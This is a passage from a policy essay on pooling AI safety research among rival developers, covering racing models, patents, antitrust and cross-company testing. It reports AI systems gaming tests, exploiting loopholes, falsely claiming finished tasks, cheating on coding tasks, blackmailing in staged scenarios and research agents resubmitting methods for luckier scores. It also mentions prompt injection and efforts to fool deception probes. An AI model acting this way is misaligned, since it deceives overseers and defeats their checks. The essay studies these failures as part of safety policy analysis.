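| 80% of their top speed | Hazard below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Above 0.4 |

A hazard of 0.45 would lead to racing in the first row, where safety research is slow, and pacing in the second, where it is fast. A company that waits for safety research gives up half its speed when that research is slow but only a fifth when it is fast, so faster research leaves less to gain from breaking away. But if the danger starts at zero and grows slowly enough above the safe level, racing can last even when safety research is nearly as fast as the companies.

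Better safety research therefore encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model and speed in Gan's. The main reason is that Fudenberg and Koh assume some level of capability carries no risk. Better safety research raises that level, so careful companies can go faster without danger. In Gan's model every level carries some risk, and better safety research mostly reduces what a company would gain by waiting. His companies also fix their research shares once and cannot respond if a rival breaks away. The case for pooling is stronger if Fudenberg and Koh are right, but it is doubtful that anyone could identify a level with no risk, and a probe that works on staged lies certainly doesn't.

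### When speed and safety compete for the same money

Gan holds safety spending fixed while companies choose their speed. In practice, a company in a hurry may take money and staff from its safety team. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) centres on this trade-off. In that model, when a fixed amount of industry resources is divided among more companies, more of it goes to speed and less to safety, and the risk rises.

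When there are more than a certain number of companies, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. Below the same cutoff, they can also reduce the risk, because each company can invest more in safety as well as speed, but above it they increase the risk.

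Pooling safety methods would save each company the cost of developing its own, which is similar to giving it extra resources. If the effect is the same, pooling would be safest among a few companies and could increase the danger when many are racing. The comparison is loose, because a shared method also reduces the resources needed for safety relative to speed, which extra money does not.

The two models also differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. According to UChicago Harris, rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too, and all of them may end up better off. In Gan's scenario, when one company slows to the common-rule speed, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. This difference may be partly because Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues let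 rivals shift resources they no longer need for speed into safety, whereas Gan does not. Gan also finds that, for small changes in speed, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps regardless, and speed up if it is small.

This bears on the argument that a careful developer can use a lead in safety to make the industry more careful. The developer's restraint helps in both models, but in Gan's it helps much less than a rule that binds everyone.

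### Sharing findings and revealing progress

A company that publishes its research may also reveal how far ahead it is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that such information can be dangerous. In their model, each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. If its safety level is s, the probability of disaster is 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how bad a team considers a rival's success, from 0 (it doesn't mind) to 1 (as bad as a disaster).

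The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams when each knows neither team's capability, only its own, or both.

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, enmity is high (µ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capability matters less, enmity is moderate (µ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

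The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut safety to stay in the race, and so does a strong team that knows its rival is close. But once teams know their own capabilities, also knowing their rivals' can be safer, as in the second row.

Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. If companies can keep new models secret until release, one of them can break away and build a lead before its rival notices. If companies doing safety research advance at half of top speed and the rival takes six months to notice, the lead would be three months of full-speed progress. Except when danger is very low or very high, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to outside evaluators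 such as METR who work inside the company.

The models disagree because they treat timing differently. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting corners. Fudenberg and Koh let companies watch and respond for as long as the race goes on, so a company that breaks away can expect its rival to race too. Frontier developers release several models a year and follow one another closely, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's assumption. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption fits better if one model could decide the race.

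Both disputes are about knowing how capable a rival is, and a company can disclose its capabilities and its safety methods separately. A developer could publish a deception probe, with its code and failures, without disclosing how capable its unreleased models are. It could also let an evaluator measure those models while keeping the probe secret. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity, which lowers the risk in their model. They add that secrecy about capabilities can hinder that trust.

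## Whether AI safety research is still at the stage where pooling fits

Models of racing developers treat safety research as a single quantity that grows at some speed. Allen and Potts's case for a temporary commons depends on details those models leave out. Their case applies to a technology while people are unsure what it is good for, nobody can effectively exclude others from it, and many people each hold part of the relevant knowledge. In late 2026, some safety methods meet these conditions much better than others.

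### Standard methods and unproven ones

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), RLHF is still the main way of training a model to be helpful and harmless. Developers also put nearly all leading models through adversarial training, building attacks on a model and training it to resist them. Many companies filter models' inputs and outputs. But developers had made little use of interpretability in their products by early 2026, and experts disagreed about how much it would ever contribute.

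| Method | Use in products | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Standard | How to avoid rewarding answers that please people but are wrong |
| Adversarial training | Almost universal | Whether it helps against attacks that developers haven't thought of |
| Input and output filters | Widespread | How well they withstand attacks designed to beat them |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Some | Whether the reasoning stays honest once developers train on it |
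| Deception probes and other checks on internals | Little | Whether they work reliably outside experiments |
| AI help for people who check difficult work | Not publicly known | Whether people can rely on it |
| Mathematical proof that a model is safe | None for large models | Whether anyone can make it work at that scale |

RLHF, adversarial training and filters have left the early stage, though all have faults. A commons loses its purpose when companies know enough to plan, which can happen long before a method works perfectly. For example, attackers can hide instructions in material that a model reads, and developers measure how often they succeed within ten attempts. That rate fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained fairly high. A company that knows how many attacks get through can decide how much to spend on stopping them, but it can't make the same calculation for a probe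 that has caught only staged lies.

Any such sorting involves judgement. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted that researchers had few shared ways to measure how mature a safeguard is or how well it works in practice. Wide use is a poor measure of either, because developers may adopt a weak method when they have nothing better.

A method can also be mature for one purpose and new for another. Developers know a lot about using RLHF to make a chatbot polite, but much less about using it on a model whose work is too difficult for the people rating it. Similarly, a deception probe might soon be an inexpensive way to choose which conversations a person should read, long before anyone could treat it as proof that a model is safe to release. The choice between pooling and ownership therefore depends on both the method and its intended use.

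### Whether each new generation of models renews the uncertainty

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether uncertainty in safety research keeps returning, as it does every season in a fishery, or fades, as it does with a typical technology.

Suppose doubt about deception probes starts at 100 on some scale, and each year of pooled research removes half of what remains. A company will develop probes on its own once doubt falls below 20. How soon that happens, if at all, depends on whether each year's new models raise new doubts.

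| Doubt at the end of each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models add no doubt | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Each new generation adds 30 points | 50 | 40 | 35 | 32.5 | 30 |

If new models add no doubt, a company can take over in the third year. If each generation adds 30 points of doubt, the pool never finishes its work, but its members always know more than they would without it.

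Some safety methods have lasted. Developers still rely on RLHF nine years after the 2017 paper. There is also evidence that a fix found on one model can work on another. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal numbers that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. In one, a hidden trigger made models misbehave almost every time. Researchers found a steering vector that prevented this in a very small model, translated it for models three and six times as large, and cut their misbehaviour to under 5%. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, likewise found that training methods developed on small models worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

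These are modest differences in size. Upadhyay and colleagues want developers to release versions of their models at 0.5% to 5% of full size for outside research, so findings would have to carry over to a model 20 to 200 times as large. Generations also differ in ways other than size. Developers may train the next model by a different process, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

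Other safety results have gone out of date. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a test that was informative for one generation can be misleading for the next. Attackers also keep finding ways around safeguards. One initiative collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers need examples of an attack before they can train a model to resist it.

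Four researchers at AISI expect the problem to grow. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that better models have more ways to misbehave and produce more complicated work, which is harder for people to check. Dishonesty also seems to get worse on harder tasks. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. A developer also can't safely release a doubtful model to find out whether it does serious harm. Most other sciences can correct their mistakes by trying things out, as physicists did when they gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible ether after experiments failed to support it.

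The evidence suggests that results last longest when people can judge a model's behaviour directly, such as when they rate ordinary chatbot answers. Results seem to go out of date sooner when a method depends on the model not recognising a test, or on people understanding work that is beyond them. Results on deception probes will probably also go out of date sooner, because developers most want the probes for cases in which a model's visible behaviour is misleading.

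Research of this kind keeps needing new information, as a fishery does every season. The difference is that attackers and developers read published research and can adapt to it, so publication can create new uncertainty sooner. This strengthens the case for continuing to pool results, but also for Hobbhahn and Chan's advice to keep some tests in reserve.

### Patents, contracts and control of the models

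IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) says OpenAI's reputation for protecting its inventions through trade secrets is years out of date. Patent offices published eleven of the company's patents and applications in 2024, and OpenAI was paying for faster decisions on them. Lumenci, which sells patent analysis, lists 61 patents for Anthropic, 60 of them bought, and no lawsuits over any of them. Such counts are only a rough guide. Nobody appears to have sued a safety researcher over a patented alignment method, but applications normally stay secret for 18 months after filing, so outsiders see them late.

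OpenAI has also pledged, in *Our approach to patents* (2025), to use its patents only defensively. The pledge lapses if someone threatens or brings a claim against the company, helps others to do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users". MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) describes these exceptions as very broad. Crouch (2024) compares the pledge to Tesla's 2014 promise to open its patents, which also left many questions unanswered, and suspects that OpenAI's pledge may turn out to be mostly public relations. A researcher who published a list of lies that OpenAI's probe misses could reasonably wonder whether the company would consider that harmful.

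The pledge also covers only patents. Ghosh notes in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that the pledge's legal force is unclear and that OpenAI can still enforce copyright, trade secrets and contracts. These other protections probably matter more to safety researchers than patents do, just as Celera's contracts held back genetic research more than gene patents did. Companies don't have to register trade secrets, so outsiders can't look up what they cover.

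Non-disclosure agreements may prevent employees and invited testers from saying that a method failed. Customers have to accept a company's terms of use, which Ghosh says are enforceable as contracts. Companies also watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts, which Bengio and colleagues note can hinder safety research. Someone who repeatedly tries to make a model lie looks much the same whether they plan to exploit the fault or report it.

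Control of the models is the strongest barrier, and it raises an objection to the whole argument about stages. If developers could always keep outsiders away from their best models, the field never had an open period for a commons to protect. OpenAI released no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and August 2025. For most of the period when language models were becoming commercially important, outsiders could study the internals of OpenAI's leading models only with its permission.

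The objection is right about research that needs a frontier model's internals, but it goes too far when applied to methods. OpenAI and DeepMind published RLHF, and other developers could use it on their own models. Anyone can invent a deception probe and try it on an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. So there was a period when ideas were open, and to a large extent it continues.

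A delay of less than a year can still matter. Suppose probes begin to fail above some level of capability, which closed models reach in January and open-weight models in November. For ten months, only the developers of the closed models can discover the failure. If they say nothing, outsiders will spend those months improving a method that no longer works on the models people are most worried about.

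In AI, companies firmly established ownership of the models while the uses of many safety methods were still unclear. As with Cornwall's steam engines, this reverses the order that Allen and Potts expect. Enthusiasts can't form a complete commons alone, because some of the knowledge they need is available only inside companies. Someone has to persuade or require the owners to contribute. One modest contribution would be the small models that Upadhyay and colleagues propose. They estimate that making and hosting one with eight billion parameters (weights) would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. A developer is therefore unlikely to refuse mainly because of the direct cost, but it might worry about what the small model would reveal.

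### Automated researchers and who holds the knowledge

AI systems that do safety research could change how widely knowledge spreads. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The Claude models outperformed human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

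In the larger study, which followed in August 2026, Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agent then posted its score and code for the other four to read. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly reduced a model's general abilities.

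The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures and improved results on tests hidden from the agents. Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each to design a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and tested the ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, taking 6.4 hours on average.

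Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise their ideas and the people couldn't. That was a serious handicap because the study scored methods by geometric mean, so a poor result on any one test sharply lowers the overall score. A method that closes 80% of the gap on three tests and 5% on a fourth scores 40%, but if it makes no progress on the fourth, it scores zero.

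The agents' best result also came from about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. If the scores of equally good methods typically varied by 3 points from one test to the next, the best of 150 would be about 8 points too high. Some of the reported comparisons are also between an average and a maximum. Anthropic says that Claude closed 85% of the gap on deception while six human researchers closed 20%, but the 20% is the average of their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

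Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs that started with a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference. This suggests that an experienced researcher's hunch is no longer a scarce contribution when a failure already has good tests. Human knowledge may still have mattered, because the agents in both groups had read the same human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published technique.

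Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time while the agents worked on sycophancy. Without the survey of earlier research, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. When the five agents couldn't read one another's results, the share fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be partly luck. The second result is a small test of pooling. All five agents were copies of the same model and started with the same knowledge, so they probably gained by building on one another's code and avoiding repeated work. A pool may be useful even when its members have the same expertise.

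This kind of research is cheap enough for outsiders to repeat. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour that the human researchers earned, so five agents cost at most $960 over 48 hours. Five GPUs would add about $2,950 at the roughly $12 per GPU-hour that Upadhyay and colleagues assume. Many university groups could afford this total, though it leaves out the cost of evaluation. Anthropic has released the code, and the models that the agents trained are freely available.

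Outsiders still depend on a frontier developer for the agents, unless an open-weight model can do the work as well. They also can't repeat the experiment closest to commercial practice. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The improved version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The comparison favours the agent because it spent those hours trying to raise that score. Only Anthropic has the early version, so outsiders can't test how well the fix lasts.

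Automation could also increase the advantage of more computing power. Suppose a university group has 10 researchers who can each think of one idea a day, and a company has 50, so the company can try five times as many ideas. Now suppose agents supply all the ideas and each trial takes one GPU half an hour. A university with 5 GPUs can run 240 trials a day, while a company with 1,000 can run 48,000, or 200 times as many. The extra trials may add little when a failure is easy to measure, since the agents often found good methods within hours. They would matter more for failures that appear only during days of work, because each trial takes much longer.

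Cheap automated research can also leave a field with fewer independent opinions. Bowkis and colleagues warn that agents with the same weights and training will tend to make the same mistakes, including some that people wouldn't think to look for. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of missing a flaw in a probe, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.03%. If they all use the same model and therefore make the same mistakes, the chance could be close to 20%, and their pooled results would look like much stronger evidence than they were. Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, so whoever runs a pool would need to check the results submitted to it.

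### How well each condition holds

Uncertainty is still high enough to justify pooling research on deception probes as evidence of safety and on ways to oversee models whose work people can't judge, but not routine improvements to RLHF or filters. Pooling probe research would no longer be justified if a probe built for one generation of models stayed accurate on the next two or three without retraining, including on lies that nobody had staged. Pooling work on filters or RLHF would be justified again if they suddenly stopped working on a new generation.

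The condition on property rights holds for ideas but not for frontier models or the companies' records of failures. Patents have done little so far to restrict safety research, and a lawsuit against an outside researcher over a safety method would be a clear sign that this was changing. Regular access to the internals of frontier models, with freedom to publish the findings, would be evidence that restrictions were easing. A new defensive patent pledge would make little difference because it would not give researchers access to the models or the failure records, which are the more important barriers.

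Distributed knowledge is the hardest to be confident about. For failures with good public tests, the knowledge needed to find a fix is becoming easy to obtain, and pooling may soon be useful mainly for avoiding repeated work. For rare failures and those without tests, people at different companies and universities probably still know things that the others need. A fairer contest, in which people could revise their ideas with the same computing power as the agents, would show how much human expertise still adds. A useful second test would give some agents a company's private records of failures and others only published research. If the private records led to much better methods, the companies would be holding knowledge that the rest of the field needs, but if they made no difference, outsiders would be missing less than they fear.

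## Arrangements between full publication and secrecy

Frontier developers hold the best models and most of the records of how those models fail, so other safety researchers can use only what the developers agree to share. By the end of 2026, developers had tried or planned several forms of limited sharing, some only among themselves and others open to selected outsiders.

### Sharing between rival companies

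The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit through which large AI companies cooperate on safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats such as attempts at unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The announcement does not mention research methods, but Felstead notes that very little is public about how the sharing works, so members may exchange those too. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no penalty for a member that does not disclose a weakness.

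A member that found a way to fool deception probes would therefore have something to report under the agreement, but one that built a better probe or gave up on a bad one would not. The agreement serves as a warning system and leaves out most of what a pool for early research would contain.

Companies also cooperate to protect what they own. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) mentions a reported partnership between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese groups from copying their proprietary work.

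In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published the results that August. In OpenAI's test of how often models state falsehoods, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 seldom did so but declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail people in staged scenarios.

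A rival company uses different tests and has no reason to overlook a fault. If each company's tests have a 30% chance of missing a given fault, and they miss faults independently, both will miss it 9% of the time. But two companies that expect to test each other again may soften their criticism. Each had only remote access to the other's models, so neither could have run a deception probe on those models' internals.

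In September 2026 the companies were negotiating a more formal version. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), a legally binding agreement would let each company test the other's commercial models remotely without keeping the data. The companies had not completed the agreement by 22 September, and neither appears to have announced it since. The rule on data would make it harder to copy a rival's model, but it would also stop a company from building a lasting collection of its rival's failures. As reported, the deal would not cover unreleased models or involve sharing any research methods.

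### Standards bodies and the White House Accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a body that would write common rules. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in July proposed an organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three companies hope to launch the body by early 2027. Its standards would cover testing before release, safety incident reporting and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody has publicly confirmed a launch.

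The companies based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA, which can fine or expel it, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but Stan reports that they went ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Without that oversight, a company could presumably leave the authority and keep selling its models, and the founders have not said how they would enforce the standards.

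Common standards suit mature work better than early-stage research. Companies can agree on how to report an incident or how many attacks a filter should stop. If they wrote a particular deception probe into a standard now, auditors would learn to run it and companies would learn to pass it, even though nobody knows whether it works on a model with a serious reason to deceive. Allen and Potts worried about this kind of early commitment to one path.

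The White House Accord has more signatories and a timetable. President Trump and executives of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Each signatory promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page, and no court can enforce it.

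On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates, which CNA (2026) reports.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for introducing controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold the first review by the board committee |

These dates all concern what each company does internally. The Accord's regular meetings come closest to a pool, but the announced timetable has no date for them. Gan expects audits of this kind to lower the risk without slowing the race, but an auditor who confirms that a company's monitoring works does not tell other companies how to build it.

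### Access for outside researchers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his September essay that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. The evaluators would have offices, badges, company laptops and "ongoing, employee-like access", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic committed to this immediately, and OpenAI said it would follow.

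OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the work.

| Organisation | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether existing safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in two separate assessments |
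| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after a model's later stages of training |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and help fix them |

Depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. This is far more access than outside researchers usually get, and it would let someone test a deception probe on the models that matter most.

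The terms for publishing are less clear than the terms for access. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish what it discovers. OpenAI has promised further reports and says public reporting is valuable, but the reported terms don't specify whether Apollo, METR and Transluce may publish a finding OpenAI would rather keep private, or how long they would have to wait. OpenAI also chose the four organisations and can presumably choose others next time. The company has reasons to be careful about what these organisations write down. In the same week, California sued it, citing 80 incidents as evidence that it had lost control of its systems.

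Assessors who work at several companies could also connect findings that no company would connect alone. Suppose a probe fails once at each of four developers, for no obvious reason. Each could reasonably call its own failure a fluke, but an assessor who had seen all four would suspect a flaw in the method. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its confidentiality agreements determine whether it can use what it learned at one when it advises the other.

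Upadhyay and colleagues propose requiring developers to release a small "analog" of each frontier model, which would help everyone rather than only the few organisations that embedded assessors help. A developer would train the analog on the same data as the full model, then train it further to imitate that model. After checking that the analog didn't make misuse easier, the developer would have to release its weights under an open licence, with training scripts and a general description of the data, one to three months after the full model went on sale. If a company refused, regulators could fine it or suspend its next release. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year. No government has adopted it.

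The cost may be much higher than Upadhyay and colleagues' estimate of $93,000. They allow 5,700 GPU-hours to train an analog with eight billion parameters from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.3 million GPU-hours to train its Llama 3 model of that size on some 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the roughly $12 per hour that Upadhyay and colleagues assume, that would cost about $16 million. A developer with its own hardware would pay less, and could save more by training the analog only to imitate the full model. But it couldn't train the analog on all the same data for under $100,000. A developer might therefore resist the rule partly because of the cost and partly for fear of what the analog would reveal.

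Staff at Martian, an AI company, made the proposal, and some of their best evidence comes from the company's own experiments. An analog would be most useful for faults that small and large models share. If a frontier model deceives only because it can plan in ways a small model can't, its analog won't show the deception, and outsiders could waste years perfecting a probe on the analog.

Public money can pay for work that no company has a reason to do, as Arrow recommended. The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from public and private backers, including Anthropic. It offers researchers grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business provides computing power. Anyone with a good enough proposal can apply, including people in fields that have paid little attention to AI, and the funders can stop paying if the work isn't done. Academic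 grant holders normally want to publish, so the project brings new knowledge into the open, but it gives the funders no power over findings that companies already have. Its budget is also a tiny fraction of OpenAI's research spending, which Trout put at over $5 billion in 2024.

### When competition law permits cooperation

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most joint research by weighing its benefits against any harm to competition. They normally treat some other agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal without weighing benefits and harms. Two companies that build a deception probe together may both improve their products, but if they agree to release new models more slowly, their customers get less, at least in the short term.

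According to European rules that Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Allen and Potts describe the same situation in their argument about scattered knowledge. Felstead also lists ways companies might cooperate, from exchanging test methods to agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a danger threshold. The following table applies the general principles to the probe, though no court has ruled on such agreements.

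| What the companies agree | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| To tell each other which lies the probe misses | Low |
| To develop the probe together, with each free to use it, improve it or drop it | Fairly low |
| To start using the probe on the same date and not to advertise it before then | High |
| To release no model that fails the probe | High, unless a government requires it |

The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures more lenient antitrust review and, if they notify the government, limits the damages they face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that this protection is only partial and a court could treat an agreement on pace as a restriction of output or innovation.

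On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the companies in California. They argue that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying customers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their central claim is that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

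The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, because cheap engineering might be unsafe. The Court held that competitors could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The AI companies could still reply that public statements of support are not an agreement. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the case was continuing in November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from it.

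Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether they need permission to cooperate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company did not need to wait for one. The Indian Express article *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver, and that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

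Part of the disagreement disappears once we separate discussing safety from limiting the speed of development. Most officials seem to agree with OpenAI about safety discussions. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the American agencies that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. But it adds that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements about pace or release dates. Amodei's plan includes "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and he has a better case for a waiver for that part.

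He is unlikely to get an exemption soon. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson compared a request for both regulation and an exemption to "moat-digging". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. The request may also have broadened, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies as seeking a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

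Pooling early safety research therefore probably needs no waiver, but legal uncertainty can still discourage it. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary by aicentral from July 2026, says the agencies had not yet replaced them. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies, much as unclear terms deterred some geneticists from using Celera's data. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, which seems a reasonable first step for a pool confined to research.

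### The car makers' smog-control pool

A pool that covers only research can still be used to restrain competition. In the early 1950s the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust contributed to Los Angeles smog. The American car makers responded in 1953 with a joint research programme run through their trade association, and in 1955 they agreed to share their pollution-control patents royalty-free. Supporters of pooling would have recommended both steps, since they reduced duplicated work and gave each company access to the others' inventions.

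In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association and the four largest car makers, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors. It alleged that they had used the programme to avoid competing. According to the complaint, they had agreed that no company would fit a new device before the others, that none would seek publicity for its own progress, and that they would limit what they paid outsiders for patents.

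The government gave examples of delay. According to the complaint, the companies could have fitted 1962 models across the country with a device that sent crankcase fumes back into the engine to burn, but they agreed to wait until 1963. In 1964 they told California that they could not control exhaust fumes before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four exhaust devices from independent manufacturers, and under Californian law this approval made such controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then found that they could equip the 1966 models with their own systems.

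The companies settled in 1969 without admitting anything. The consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls. It also restricted their exchange of confidential technical information and their joint statements to regulators, and required them to license the pooled patents to anyone for free. There was no trial, so no court tested the government's evidence. Exhaust control was also a hard technical problem, and some of the delay might have happened anyway.

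Free sharing can remove the reward for moving first. Suppose a device costs $30 million to develop. Once it exists, regulators will require it, and each of four car makers will lose $10 million in profit.

| Who develops the device | What others pay for it | Developer's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| A car maker that can sell licences | $15 million from each of three rivals | +$5 million |
| A car maker in a royalty-free pool | Nothing | −$40 million |
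| An independent manufacturer | $15 million from each of four car makers | +$30 million |

Splitting the development cost doesn't make the research worthwhile for the pool's members, since each would still lose $17.5 million. Even if the research were free, each would lose $10 million when it succeeded. The members therefore share an interest in not finding the answer, and they can discover this through the pool. The independent manufacturer has no such interest, which may be why outsiders ended the delay in 1964.

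Cornwall's mines shared their results just as freely and kept improving, partly because their engineers competed for reputation. The car makers had allegedly agreed not to compete even for that. Individual car buyers also gained little from a cleaner exhaust, whereas mine owners saved money when their engines burned less coal.

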